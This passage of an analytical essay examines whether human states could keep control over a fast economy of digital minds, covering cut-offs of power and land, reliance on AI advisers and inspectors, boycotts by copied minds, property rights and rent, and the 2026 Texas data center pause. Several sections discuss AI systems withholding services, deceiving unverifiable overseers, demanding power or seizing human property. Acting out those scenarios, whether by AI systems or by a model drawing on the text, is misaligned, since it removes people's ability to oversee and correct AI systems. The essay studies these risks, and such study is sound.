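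The damage from such a strike, or from the state's own cut-off, depends on how much stops at once and how long it takes to replace. Replacement may come to take longer because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, once people expect a job to be automated, they stop training for it and firms stop paying for the training, even before the machines are ready. A government that switched off its digital air traffic controllers after ten years of relying on them might find that the last human ones had retired. It could pay people to keep practising, much as it pays for an army in peacetime, but it would have to fund those skills every year even if nobody used them.

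Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which restrains a government that wants to harm its own people. They fear that automated forces would remove this restraint and make the government stronger. The restraint might return if the forces consisted of digital minds with ties to the digital society. A digital officer with thousands of subjective years of friendships there might refuse to help cut off the society's electricity.

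In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) say that AI companies can weaken a state by resisting its rules or threatening to move, but can also strengthen it with surveillance, weapons and economic growth. This dependence is hard to refuse because each new service helps the state against its rivals and criminals while giving the supplier more power over it.

### Advice and enforcement

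A finance minister who cannot follow the fast economy will need somebody to explain it, and the best-informed advisers would be digital minds. Carvalho retells a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government instructions for paying off the national debt and warns it to follow them exactly. The government fails to, the economy collapses, and the yogurt, which had expected the failure, demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan. Carvalho reads the yogurt as the human elite who will control AI, but under either reading the government could not check the advice and so could not tell whether the warning was honest or a trap.

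More staff would not solve this. Suppose reading a draft law takes a tenth as long as writing it. A digital mind that drafts laws 1,000 times as fast as a human, and keeps human office hours, would then occupy 100 human readers full time. In practice the readers would ask other digital minds for summaries. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that any human review of AI decisions may itself depend on more AI.

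The same difficulty affects licences and inspections. If digital minds collect the evidence, judge it and draft the penalty, the state relies on them to report whether digital minds have obeyed the law. The evidence may be accurate, but ministers would have no independent way to check it, and the inspectors would also decide which cases to bring to ministers.

Kulveit and colleagues add that law changes when machines write and interpret it. Human officials apply rules with some discretion, and people who appear before them can usually follow the argument. Laws that AI systems developed among themselves might become too complicated for anyone to use without an AI's help. Members of parliament would then be responsible for statutes whose effects they could explain only by repeating what they had been told.

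### Rivalry between states

A government that foresaw this could choose to stay less dependent, but its economy would grow more slowly, and its rivals might not make the same choice. Suppose one state's safeguards lengthen the doubling time of its digital economy from one month to two. After six months, a rival that started at the same size but adopted no safeguards would have a digital economy eight times as large as the first state's (64 times its original size, compared with 8).

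Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI influence will mostly serve as stopgaps, because the more value a limit gives up, the more people gain by getting around it. If only some countries adopt a limit, the most powerful economies may also end up where the population has the least control. Carvalho expects governments that fear their rivals and badly need growth to give AI companies a separate legal sphere with lighter rules. Singh and Reuel note that a company can discourage strict oversight merely by threatening to relocate, and they name Singapore as a country whose economy now depends closely on the decisions of global technology firms.

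Bremmer's own change of view shows, however, that rivalry does not always favor the companies. In 2021 he sketched three possible futures. Technology companies might replace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order, states might reassert control over a divided internet in a technological cold war, or state dominance might give way to a new order led by the companies. His 2025 revision describes a mixture. Tension between the United States and China led governments to ban exports, blacklist firms and pay for factories at home. Companies that relied on open markets, such as Apple, suffered, while those close to the American government, such as Microsoft and Palantir, did well. China brought its technology sector firmly under state control.

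Bremmer sees a different danger in the United States, where he thinks public and private power are merging. The revision weakens the idea that states simply lose to the companies they depend on, since both leading states became more assertive. But a state could still stay strong while its supplier gains influence over how it uses that strength. A digital society with that influence would have little to fear from the state's power to cut it off, because its allies would be among the officials deciding whether to do so.

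### Would digital minds act as one?

Every state depends on farmers, but farmers seldom dictate to governments because there are many of them and they compete. A farmer who refuses to sell loses the sale to a neighbor. A group that a state depends on has power over it only if somebody can arrange for the group's members to withhold what they supply. Carvalho accepts this condition, and his warning about national strikes depends on how well the leading AI companies are protected from competitors who could catch up.

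Digital minds might find it easier than farmers to act together. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, as Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, competition would fill the world mostly with copies of a few extremely productive people. Copies might reach the same decision without discussing it. Suppose a boycott needs every supplier to take part, and each is 90% likely to do so. If ten suppliers decide independently, the boycott has a 35% chance of holding, and with fifty the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the suppliers are all copies who decide alike, the chance is 90% for any number of them.

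The speed of a digital society would give its members more time to organize a boycott, and the society could use its private rules to fine or exclude any member who kept selling to the state.

But copies of the same person can have opposed interests despite their similar characters. If two copies of an engineer want the same contract, the state could offer it to whichever one breaks the boycott first. Hanson's ems live in a fiercely competitive economy, which makes a lasting agreement among them less likely. A boycott seems most plausible when the state threatens something they all share, such as the electricity supply, and least plausible when it taxes only some of them.

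A state could try to keep its suppliers divided. If a hundred firms of digital minds provide hospital services and have capacity to spare, officials can withdraw one firm's licence and its patients will go to the others. If there is only one firm, officials have to choose between tolerating it and closing the hospitals. Besides lowering prices, competition policy, which Carvalho treats as a critical tool, would then let the state cut off some firms without losing essential services.

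Lindblom's mechanism, however, works even when suppliers are divided, because it does not require them to act together. If a government sets the price of grain too low, each farmer plants less, without a meeting or a demand. A digital sector with a million independent firms could respond to an unwelcome rule in the same way. The objection about farmers is therefore a good answer to the fear of ultimatums, but a weaker answer to the claim that governments would avoid whatever made the fast economy shrink. In farm policy itself, governments take care over how suppliers will respond.

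### Could a state run fast institutions of its own?

A slow state could speed up some of its departments by employing digital minds as inspectors, judges and advisers, and running them as fast as the society they deal with. Kulveit and colleagues propose related remedies, including faster democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and a requirement that AI systems produce work that humans can understand.

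Inspection might take relatively little power. The society in the earlier example uses 1.3 gigawatts. Assuming again that reading takes a tenth as long as writing, inspectors running on equally efficient hardware could read everything the society wrote with 130 megawatts, or a random 1% of it with 1.3 megawatts. They would need their own data center and power supply, so that a cut-off did not stop them too, and their capacity would have to double whenever the society doubled.

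Such an inspectorate could do much that human officials can't, such as following the society's trials as they happened and telling a minister what a new private rule meant without asking the people who wrote it. The gain could be large if its interests agreed closely with the ministry's. In the earlier example of an overloaded ministry, raising the agreement α from 0.6 to 0.95 lifts the ministry's expected payoff from 0.56B to 0.86B, although the ministry would still be approving most proposals unread.

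So part of the dependence moves inside the state. That is still an improvement, because a government can choose its own officials, dismiss them one at a time and have separate offices check each other's work. Kulveit and colleagues mention that AI officials would also appeal to governments because, if successfully controlled, they would not take bribes or build independent power bases. But checks are less effective if the offices are too alike. Two inspectors who each miss 10% of violations will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but two copies of one mind may miss the same 10%.

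The original worry of *Gradual Disempowerment* would remain even if fast officials were completely loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because a state that no longer needs human clerks, soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to listen to them. Fast institutions might therefore strengthen a government against the digital society but leave citizens with less power over that government. A legislature could reserve a few decisions for humans to investigate properly, such as whether to order a cut-off, but its members would probably still have to ask their fast officials to estimate how many people it would harm.

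## The view that owning scarce inputs matters more than the power to cut them off

Even if a state were never willing to order a cut-off, it and its citizens might still own land, power stations or shares in the firms that run data centers, and collect an income from them. On this third view, humans stay influential as landlords and shareholders of the fast economy, without needing to threaten anyone. Whether this works depends on how much of that economy's income would go to the owners of physical inputs, and on whether fast minds would keep paying them.

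### Retired in a rich country

Hanson expects ems to do nearly all jobs better than people soon after they arrive. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he predicts that humans would quickly have to retire but would collectively be rich and get richer fast. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan published by Econlib (2016), he says humans might for a while own most of the em world and so direct how its spare resources were spent. Caplan compares these owners to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't need pity because they don't assemble cars themselves. Anyone who owned nothing beforehand would miss out, so Hanson advises people to get assets or insurance in advance. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* lists stocks, real estate and intellectual property among the assets he thinks likely to keep their value.

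Ems might keep paying people who do no work if the same law covered both. In *Prefer Law To Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the situation to choosing a foreign country to retire in. You wouldn't care much whether the locals shared your values or needed your skills. You would want low prices, some people you liked, and laws that kept anyone from robbing you. He concludes that humans should care less about what very capable robots want than about whether the robots settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves. If they do, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable but not central place in their world.

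Hanson relies on shared law rather than the robots' kindness. Strong parties need courts and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and weak parties who use the same ones get some protection too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, also on Overcoming Bias, he proposes strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for later years and pay younger ones to keep old loyalties. Once these contracts were established in law, our descendants should hesitate to break them, because doing so might undermine other contracts too.

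Guive Assadi defends a recent version of this argument. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he accepts a scenario in which AIs do basically all the work and humans live off the land and corporations they own. Humans would presumably not own the AIs, since the AIs would have property rights too. According to *The case for AI property rights*, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that each party respects because it expects the others to. If AIs took the property of idle humans, they would weaken the expectation that protects their own property.

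This gives digital minds a reason to respect human property only if they have property to lose. *Consider granting AIs freedom* recommends legal rights for AIs partly because AIs with a stake in the law have less reason to rebel or steal. A state could not count on the same restraint if it treated digital minds as equipment, or if it seized data centers whenever it disliked a policy, because seizures would show its tenants that property rights offer little protection. Routine cut-offs could therefore put the owners' income at risk.

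### When a scarce input earns a growing share

As digital work becomes more plentiful, the share of the fast economy's income going to owners of a fixed physical input can rise to almost everything or fall to almost nothing. The outcome depends on how easily digital work and that input can substitute for each other.

Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the fixed physical input, D the amount of digital work and Y total output:

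Y = (0.1·K^ρ + 0.9·D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how much users change their mix of inputs when prices change. Suppose the physical input becomes 10% more expensive relative to digital work. With an elasticity of 0.5, users raise the ratio of digital work to physical input by about 5%, which is too little to offset the higher price, so the physical input takes up a larger share of their budget. With an elasticity of 2, they raise the ratio by about 20%, and the physical input's share shrinks.

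Suppose competition pays each input what an extra unit of it adds to output. An extra unit of K adds 0.1·K^(ρ − 1)·Y^(1 − ρ). Multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives the share of income that goes to K's owners:

0.1·K^ρ / (0.1·K^ρ + 0.9·D^ρ).

At the start K and D are both 1, so the owners receive 10%. D then grows to 100 while K stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and D^ρ is 0.01, so the owners' share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and D^ρ is 10, so the share is 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 1%. In the limiting case of an elasticity of exactly 1, the share stays at 10%.

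| | Total output | Share going to K | Income of K's owners | Income from digital work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D = 100, elasticity 0.5 | 9.2 | 92% | 8.4 | 0.76 |
| D = 100, elasticity 1 | 63 | 10% | 6.3 | 57 |
| D = 100, elasticity 2 | 83 | 1% | 0.91 | 82 |

The owners get richer in every case. Even when their share falls to 1%, their income rises about ninefold because the economy is 83 times as large. But when their share is 92%, the economy grows only ninefold, and no amount of added digital work could make it grow more than tenfold. Digital workers as a group would earn less than at the start, despite doing a hundred times as much work.

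They would have good reason to look for a way around the bottleneck. If chips are the fixed input, better software could provide one. Suppose programmers make each chip do the work of ten, so that K counts as 10 in the formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and D still at 100, the owners' share falls from 92% to 53%, but their income rises from 8.4 to about 28 because the whole economy is less constrained. Chip owners would therefore gain from the first improvements but lose from later ones, with their income falling to 1.2 if each chip did the work of a thousand.

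Nobody knows what the elasticity would be, and it probably would not stay constant. Over a week it is close to zero, because a data center without electricity does no work. Over several years, builders can redesign chips, move sites and use less power for each task. Owners of a scarce input might therefore collect a very large share early and a much smaller one later.

### Restrepo's result on computing power

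In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it. Hospitality and the arts might be examples.

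He assumes that a finite amount of computing can replicate every kind of human work, including physical work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Under these assumptions, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If some bottleneck were left to humans alone, it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and shifting computers to it would raise output. When all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

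Y = A·(Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing, H is human skill measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People still earn wages, because their work saves computing. But H is fixed while Q grows, so labor's share of income tends to zero and the share going to computing tends to 100%.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, so 8 billion brains would together perform up to 8 × 10^27. If the world's computers reached 10^30, earnings from work would be less than 1% of total income. Today's computers have a peak capacity of about 10^21, so the result describes a distant limit.

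The rising share going to computing benefits data center owners less if they don't expand. Each unit of computing earns A however many units there are, and the share rises because people keep adding units. An owner who never bought another chip would collect the same income, but it would be a shrinking part of the economy. To keep a constant share, owners would have to keep reinvesting at the pace of the whole industry.

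The result also depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Restrepo points out that his proof that workers as a group gain does not carry over if the economy needs other finite resources. He argues, however, that wages and returns to land combined would still rise, and that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. If land or energy stayed fixed and were hard to replace, the economy would look more like the 92% case above, and the income would go to landowners rather than chip owners.

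### Land, energy and chips earn different kinds of income

Economists define rent as income above what is needed to keep an input in supply. A well-located site earns rent because nobody can make another one in the same place. Chips are manufactured, so high earnings during a shortage give manufacturers a reason to make more.

| Income | What keeps supply scarce | What could bring the income down |
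|---|---|---|
| Land rent | Nobody can add land at a given location | Denser buildings; tenants who choose another location |
| Energy rent | Good sites and fuel are limited, as eventually is the heat the Earth can shed | New power plants; chips that need less power |
| Chip income | Factories take years to build | New factories; better chips and software |

A chip that costs $10,000 to make and lasts five years has to earn about $2,000 a year, plus interest, to be worth making. In a shortage it might earn $10,000 a year, but each new factory would push those earnings closer to $2,000. A state that taxed away the extra $8,000 would discourage the factory that would have ended the shortage. A tax on land rent has no such effect, because the amount of land stays the same.

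Land rent can be large even in a slow economy. IPPR's *Owning the Future*, an undated report from a British think tank, values land in the United Kingdom at £5 trillion, more than half the country's net worth and more than five times its value in 1995. In a digital economy, the rent might be far more concentrated. If ems crowd into a few dense cities, as Hanson expects, landlords there could charge high rents, while the owner of a wheat farm on another continent would gain little.

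Energy could be cheap at first and later become very expensive. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at around 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would multiply energy use about a thousandfold, which would take ten months at Hanson's growth rate. Until then, competition among builders of solar panels could keep energy rents low. Eventually waste heat would limit energy use, because a machine economy that released too much would make the planet uninhabitable. Permission to release heat would then be the scarce asset, and governments could create and sell it, as some now sell carbon permits.

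Shulman thinks rent could become an excellent source of public revenue at that stage. High taxes on wages and investment now shrink the economy. Once natural resources were the limit on growth, a government could auction them at the market price with very little harm to output. He imagines a person who could earn $500,000 a year in wages but would receive $100 million from redistributed resource revenue, and he expects voters in democracies to choose the redistribution easily. A state that lived on such income would also need its citizens less, as rentier states already do. Norway and Alaska have shared their oil money widely, but in some other countries a small elite has stolen much of the oil money.

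Countries would also receive unequal shares of the rent. Shulman notes that Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometer and Canada has two or three. Allocating heat permits by population would reduce this inequality, as would a common claim on the oceans, which hold most of the Earth's natural resources. States would have to agree on either arrangement, and those with the most land or the strongest AI industries would have the least to gain.

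An auction also helps a landlord who doesn't know how much a tenant will earn. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners knew what a field could yield and could charge farmers nearly all of it, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. A ministry that leased land to fast minds would know even less, but it could let them bid against each other. If two bidders each expected to earn $1 million a year from a site, competition would push the annual rent close to $1 million, even if no official understood their business. But the rent might be close to zero if the bidders were copies of one mind that had agreed not to compete.

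### Income is not the same as control

A person can receive income from a machine without any say over what it does. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), published by the research organization Epoch AI, sorts proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens. The essay doesn't predict who would end up in control.

A universal basic income gives people cash and leaves capital with its present owners. Citizens can influence these owners only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund goes further, because the state owns shares, votes them, and collects dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital gives the shares directly to citizens, so their dividends don't pass through the state.

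In an extreme version of this idea, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen valuable equipment with a kill switch, which the owner could use much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly, but they use it to show what tangible control would mean. Owners who want more than a promise of income need some way to stop the equipment if that promise is broken, so the example ties ownership back to the power to cut off inputs, now divided among millions of people.

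Shares offer less because investors can often do little beyond preventing the worst abuses. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* attributes this to managers knowing a company better than its investors do and having more reason to care about it. The General Motors shareholders in Caplan's example at least understand what the company makes. In a firm run at 1,000 times human speed, a thousand subjective years would pass between annual meetings, and shareholders would have formal authority over managers whose decisions they could hardly follow.

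Trammell and Ho don't think people need control to receive an income. Developed countries already make large transfers to the elderly and disabled, whose labor the market values little. Taxpayers keep funding them partly because the law punishes anyone who stops, and this arrangement could continue indefinitely. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that this support could weaken once human labor matters less. Workers today have a reason to support the elderly because they expect to grow old themselves, but digital minds would not expect to become human.

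### Would fast minds honour old titles?

Caplan accepts that humans would start out rich but doubts they would stay rich. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That figure implies about 100 em generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, ems running 1,000 times faster than humans would go through 40 generations a year, giving an 18% annual chance of expropriation. At 4,000 times faster, they would go through 160 generations, and the chance would be 55%. Even at 18% a year, human property would have about one chance in 400 of lasting thirty calendar years.

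Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than Hanson intended. He was offering "a reasonable hope" about an era that might last a year or two, and could say little about what followed. Caplan's calculation assumes the same risk in every generation. That risk might fall if property law became more entrenched with age, as Hanson hopes contract law would, or rise as the ems forgot why they were paying.

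The focal-point argument can also be put in numbers. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and digital minds consider seizing it and dividing it in proportion to what each already has. If property otherwise stays secure, each mind's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). Suppose also that there is a chance p that the seizure destroys respect for property in general and everyone loses everything. On average, each mind gains if

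(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1, which means h > p.

If humans own 1% of the wealth, a 2% risk of general collapse is enough to make seizure a bad bet, but if they own 92%, the risk would have to be above 92%. Shared institutions therefore protect human owners best when they own little, and much less well when scarcity has made them extremely rich. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a smaller risk would deter cautious digital minds and humans would presumably resist.

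The size of p depends on whether digital minds see humans as a separate class. If they do, they could pass a law that takes only human property, with little fear that such seizures would spread to their own. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson therefore advises making the line between "them" and "us" less salient than other divisions. Mixed ownership would help, for example if humans and digital minds held shares in the same firms, recorded in the same register.

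If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* questions whether AIs would need such institutions among themselves. One AI might gain control of everything, or several might merge or build a single successor that combined their goals. An AI with no equals would not need courts, so p would be close to zero. The page calls this outcome a hard call, not a certainty. The objection is weaker against a society of many competing minds like the one Hanson describes.

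Owners could also lose their position without any theft. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* observed that hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth, which would hurt people with fixed pensions more than people with land. *Dos Capital* objects that nobody has explained why humans should be presumed to keep most capital over time. Whether they would depends on how new fortunes arise. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* retells an argument in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same rate of return, so existing fortunes keep their relative sizes. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that new entrants will capture some of each round of growth. The original owners' share would halve in 69 rounds if entrants took 1% each time, and would fall to about 0.1% in ten rounds if they took half.

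The low wages Hanson predicts would help the old owners keep their share of wealth, because ems who barely cover their running costs can't save much. The old owners would lose share mainly to digital founders and managers, who could build new firms that human investors had never heard of. Owning land would partly protect them, since a new firm still needs somewhere to put its computers. But the aristocracy owned land too, and its relative power faded once factories could produce far more per acre than farms.

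### What the income could buy

Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if property rights hold and owners keep receiving rent, humans could still lose in two ways. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but steer less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans need.

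Hanson's picture is gentler because his ems want to live close together, leaving the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". That seems a fair inference about the space their computers would need, but supplying the power would take more room. Turning 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth into electricity with panels that are 50% efficient would mean covering a tenth of the planet's surface, or about a third of its land if the panels were all on land. Energy companies would be bidding for farms far from any em city long before then.

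High land and energy prices help owners and hurt people who have to buy. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the price of using the fixed input rises 84-fold. A family that owns as much of the input as it uses is no worse off, but one that has to pay for it from a fixed income might be unable to. Some people in a country could therefore have the comfortable retirement Hanson describes while others fall into the poverty that Kulveit and colleagues fear, depending on whether they held land, or a claim on the state's rent, when prices rose.

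Owners of scarce inputs can keep their standard of living more easily than their influence, because influence depends more on their share of the economy's income than on the amount they receive. With an elasticity of 2, the owners' income is nine times higher, but their share has fallen from 10% to 1%. They can buy nine times as many ordinary goods if prices stay the same. But if they want to decide which industries grow, or finance a political campaign that digital firms oppose, they have to compete with people who receive the other 99% of income.

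A state could protect its citizens from being outbid by keeping some land and electricity off the market. Doing so would become more expensive as the fast economy grew. If a hectare of farmland earns $1,000 a year from wheat and a digital tenant offers $100,000, keeping it for wheat costs the owner $99,000 a year in lost income. Citizens who received the rent would be tempted to vote for leasing more land, and they could import food as long as it was still grown elsewhere.

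## Which states control land, electricity, data centers and chips

A state needs some control over an input to cut it off or collect rent on it. Today's data centers are the closest analogy to where a digital society would live, and several states and many firms share control of the inputs those centers need. The table shows how that control is usually divided.

| Input | Title | Jurisdiction | Operational control | When a cut-off takes effect | How selective it can be |
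|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Private owners, sometimes governments | Host state, often through a county or city | Officials who issue permits | Months, and mostly for new building | Project by project |
| Electricity and grid connection | Power and grid companies | Host state | Grid operator, or the site itself if it makes its own power | Seconds, or when batteries and generators run out | Site by site |
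| Data centers | Cloud and property companies, some governments | Host state and the operator's home state | The operator's engineers | Minutes | Customer by customer |
| Network links | Telephone and cable companies | The states at each end | Network engineers | Seconds | By route, site or address |
| Chips and the machines that make them | Whoever bought them | States where the designers, factories and toolmakers are | Whoever has them in the building | Years | By buyer or country, until someone resells them |

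A government can cut power to a site on its own territory in seconds, but not to the same company's sites in other countries. The few states that control chip production can deny new chips to buyers almost everywhere, but the effect takes years.

### Land and permits

Every state has land, so most governments can use it as leverage, though a local body often decides how. For example, the trade publication DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new data center applications.

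Permits restrain building even when nobody intends them as a threat. Richardson and colleagues reviewed data centers outside the United States and found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12% of projects. The most common causes were politics or regulation in the host country, and shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. In the Netherlands, where a quarter of the projects had setbacks, environmental rules repeatedly delayed planning.

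Refusing a permit only stops expansion, but that could be a large loss for a growing society. A society that would otherwise double every month loses a 64-fold expansion if a permit takes six months and it has nowhere else to build. Officials judge each application separately, so they can choose between projects but not between the tenants of one building.

### Electricity: the Texas pause

Grid operators can disconnect a large customer in seconds. Governments more often exercise control over electricity by refusing to connect new customers, as Texas did on a large scale in 2026. Texas is not sovereign, but it otherwise resembles a slow state, and a single grid serves most of its territory.

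Companies had asked the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand. About 90% of it was for data centers, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). The grid's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the head of the state's Public Utility Commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

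On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the commission and ERCOT, telling them to audit every data center in the connection process before any could move forward. The order covered data centers of all types and sizes, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT stopped its planning study for the first batch of large projects and said it would not let new data centers switch on until it had verified them. The order did not cut off sites that were already running.

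Abbott did this without a vote, and the legal paperwork came afterwards. ERCOT's rules required it to classify the first batch of projects on August 7. According to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*, ERCOT missed that date and asked on August 10 to be excused, and the commission had still not ruled when it met on August 14. A slow state can therefore impose a pause within a day if its executive is willing to act before the legal paperwork is done.

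The order seemed unlikely to cover projects in the roughly 50 counties that ERCOT does not serve, or projects that planned to generate all their own power without connecting to the grid. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects until ERCOT had finished. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that he set no end date. The halt made it harder for off-grid projects to go ahead, because a gas-fired power plant needs an air permit even if it is not connected to the grid. However, Kern cites a report by two campaign groups that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centers within days of Abbott's letter. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits.

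The state's clearest gain was information. Abbott had complained that some data centers ignored an earlier official survey of their water and power use. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reported that in September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 projects, this time with their grid connections at stake. The survey had more than 250 questions, yet 95% of the projects had answered by early December, according to *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (KEDT, 2026). ERCOT then asked the same companies for permission to publish some of their answers, which was optional, and six projects agreed. Companies may be more reluctant to inform the public than a regulator, but the contrast still suggests that the threat to withhold a connection was much of the reason they answered the survey.

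The pause did less to stop construction. Kern reports that the environmental agency returned to normal permit reviews on November 16, before ERCOT had published its findings, and that the first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. He adds that the projects actually being built tend to have their own power and a committed customer, such as a plant that Chevron will use to supply Microsoft without the grid. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to impose her own moratorium after taking office in January.

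Texas officials also had wide discretion over which projects would pass. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out that Abbott's letter listed the information to collect but set no standard for passing, so two similar projects might get opposite answers. Officials could therefore apply pressure selectively, but companies could not predict how they would decide. A firm has less reason to offer a concession if it doesn't know which one will satisfy an official.

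Minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience the four months from Abbott's letter to early December as about 334 years, and they would keep working throughout. Texas also has a legal basis for acting much faster in a grid emergency, because a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires large new electricity users to accept disconnection. Legislators wrote this rule to protect the grid, but officials and engineers would already have a procedure for switching off a data center because of it.

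### Who runs the data centers

Richardson and colleagues studied which governments could make legal claims on data centers through the companies that operate them. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. They searched by hand when it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves using news stories, government announcements and industry reports. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

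| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a modest number of very large sites. Chinese companies run 6% of the projects outside China but account for only 1% of the investment there. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, but this figure appears to count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the share is about 49%.

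The sample includes only publicly known projects, and the researchers think it understates Chinese-held computing. Asking about "sovereign" projects probably also skewed the sample toward those that governments liked to talk about.

They then estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim jurisdiction over. About 54% is on American soil, according to a market research firm, and American companies operate 48% of the rest if investment is a fair measure of computing:

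0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76.

This total treats every site with an unknown operator as beyond American reach. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of investment, and applying that figure to the sites with unknown operators would raise the total to nearly 90%. Adding the missing Chinese sites would lower it. Either way, the United States has a legal claim on far more computing than it hosts.

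Hosting a data center gives a state little more than the power to shut it down. The operator's home government has much more precise control, because it can order the company to keep records, check what customers are doing or suspend one of them.

Technology companies now sell products that they say will give governments more control over computing and data. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. It finds that they can increase domestic control, but often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign companies. For example, a government might keep the keys to its data but still need the foreign company for updates and repairs.

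The home government's power is also limited. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries. A host could seize the building if it objected to an American order, or close the site even if the United States wanted it open. The operator's home state therefore has more precise control, but the host would probably win an open dispute over whether the site runs at all.

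### Compute North, South and Desert

Many countries could not close a large cloud provider's data centers because they host none. Providers organize their data centers into "cloud regions", which are linked clusters where customers can rent computing. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, run by six large American and Chinese providers, in October 2023. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the graphics chips that AI uses. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, which together is nearly half.

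They sorted countries by the best chip on offer, because training a new AI model requires more powerful chips than running a finished one.

| Group | Best Nvidia chips for rent | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | 17: the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, India, France and the Netherlands |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | 13, including Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan |
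| Compute Desert | None | All the rest |

Only the United States and the Netherlands had regions with the H100. China had none, partly because of American export controls. Taiwan is in the Compute South, with few advanced AI chips running at home, even though its factories make most of the world's supply.

The categories are rough, because a region with a few dozen chips counts as much as one with thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, so chips are probably more concentrated than the counts show. The census also leaves out private data centers, Google's own AI chips and government supercomputers. Finland falls in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 graphics processors.

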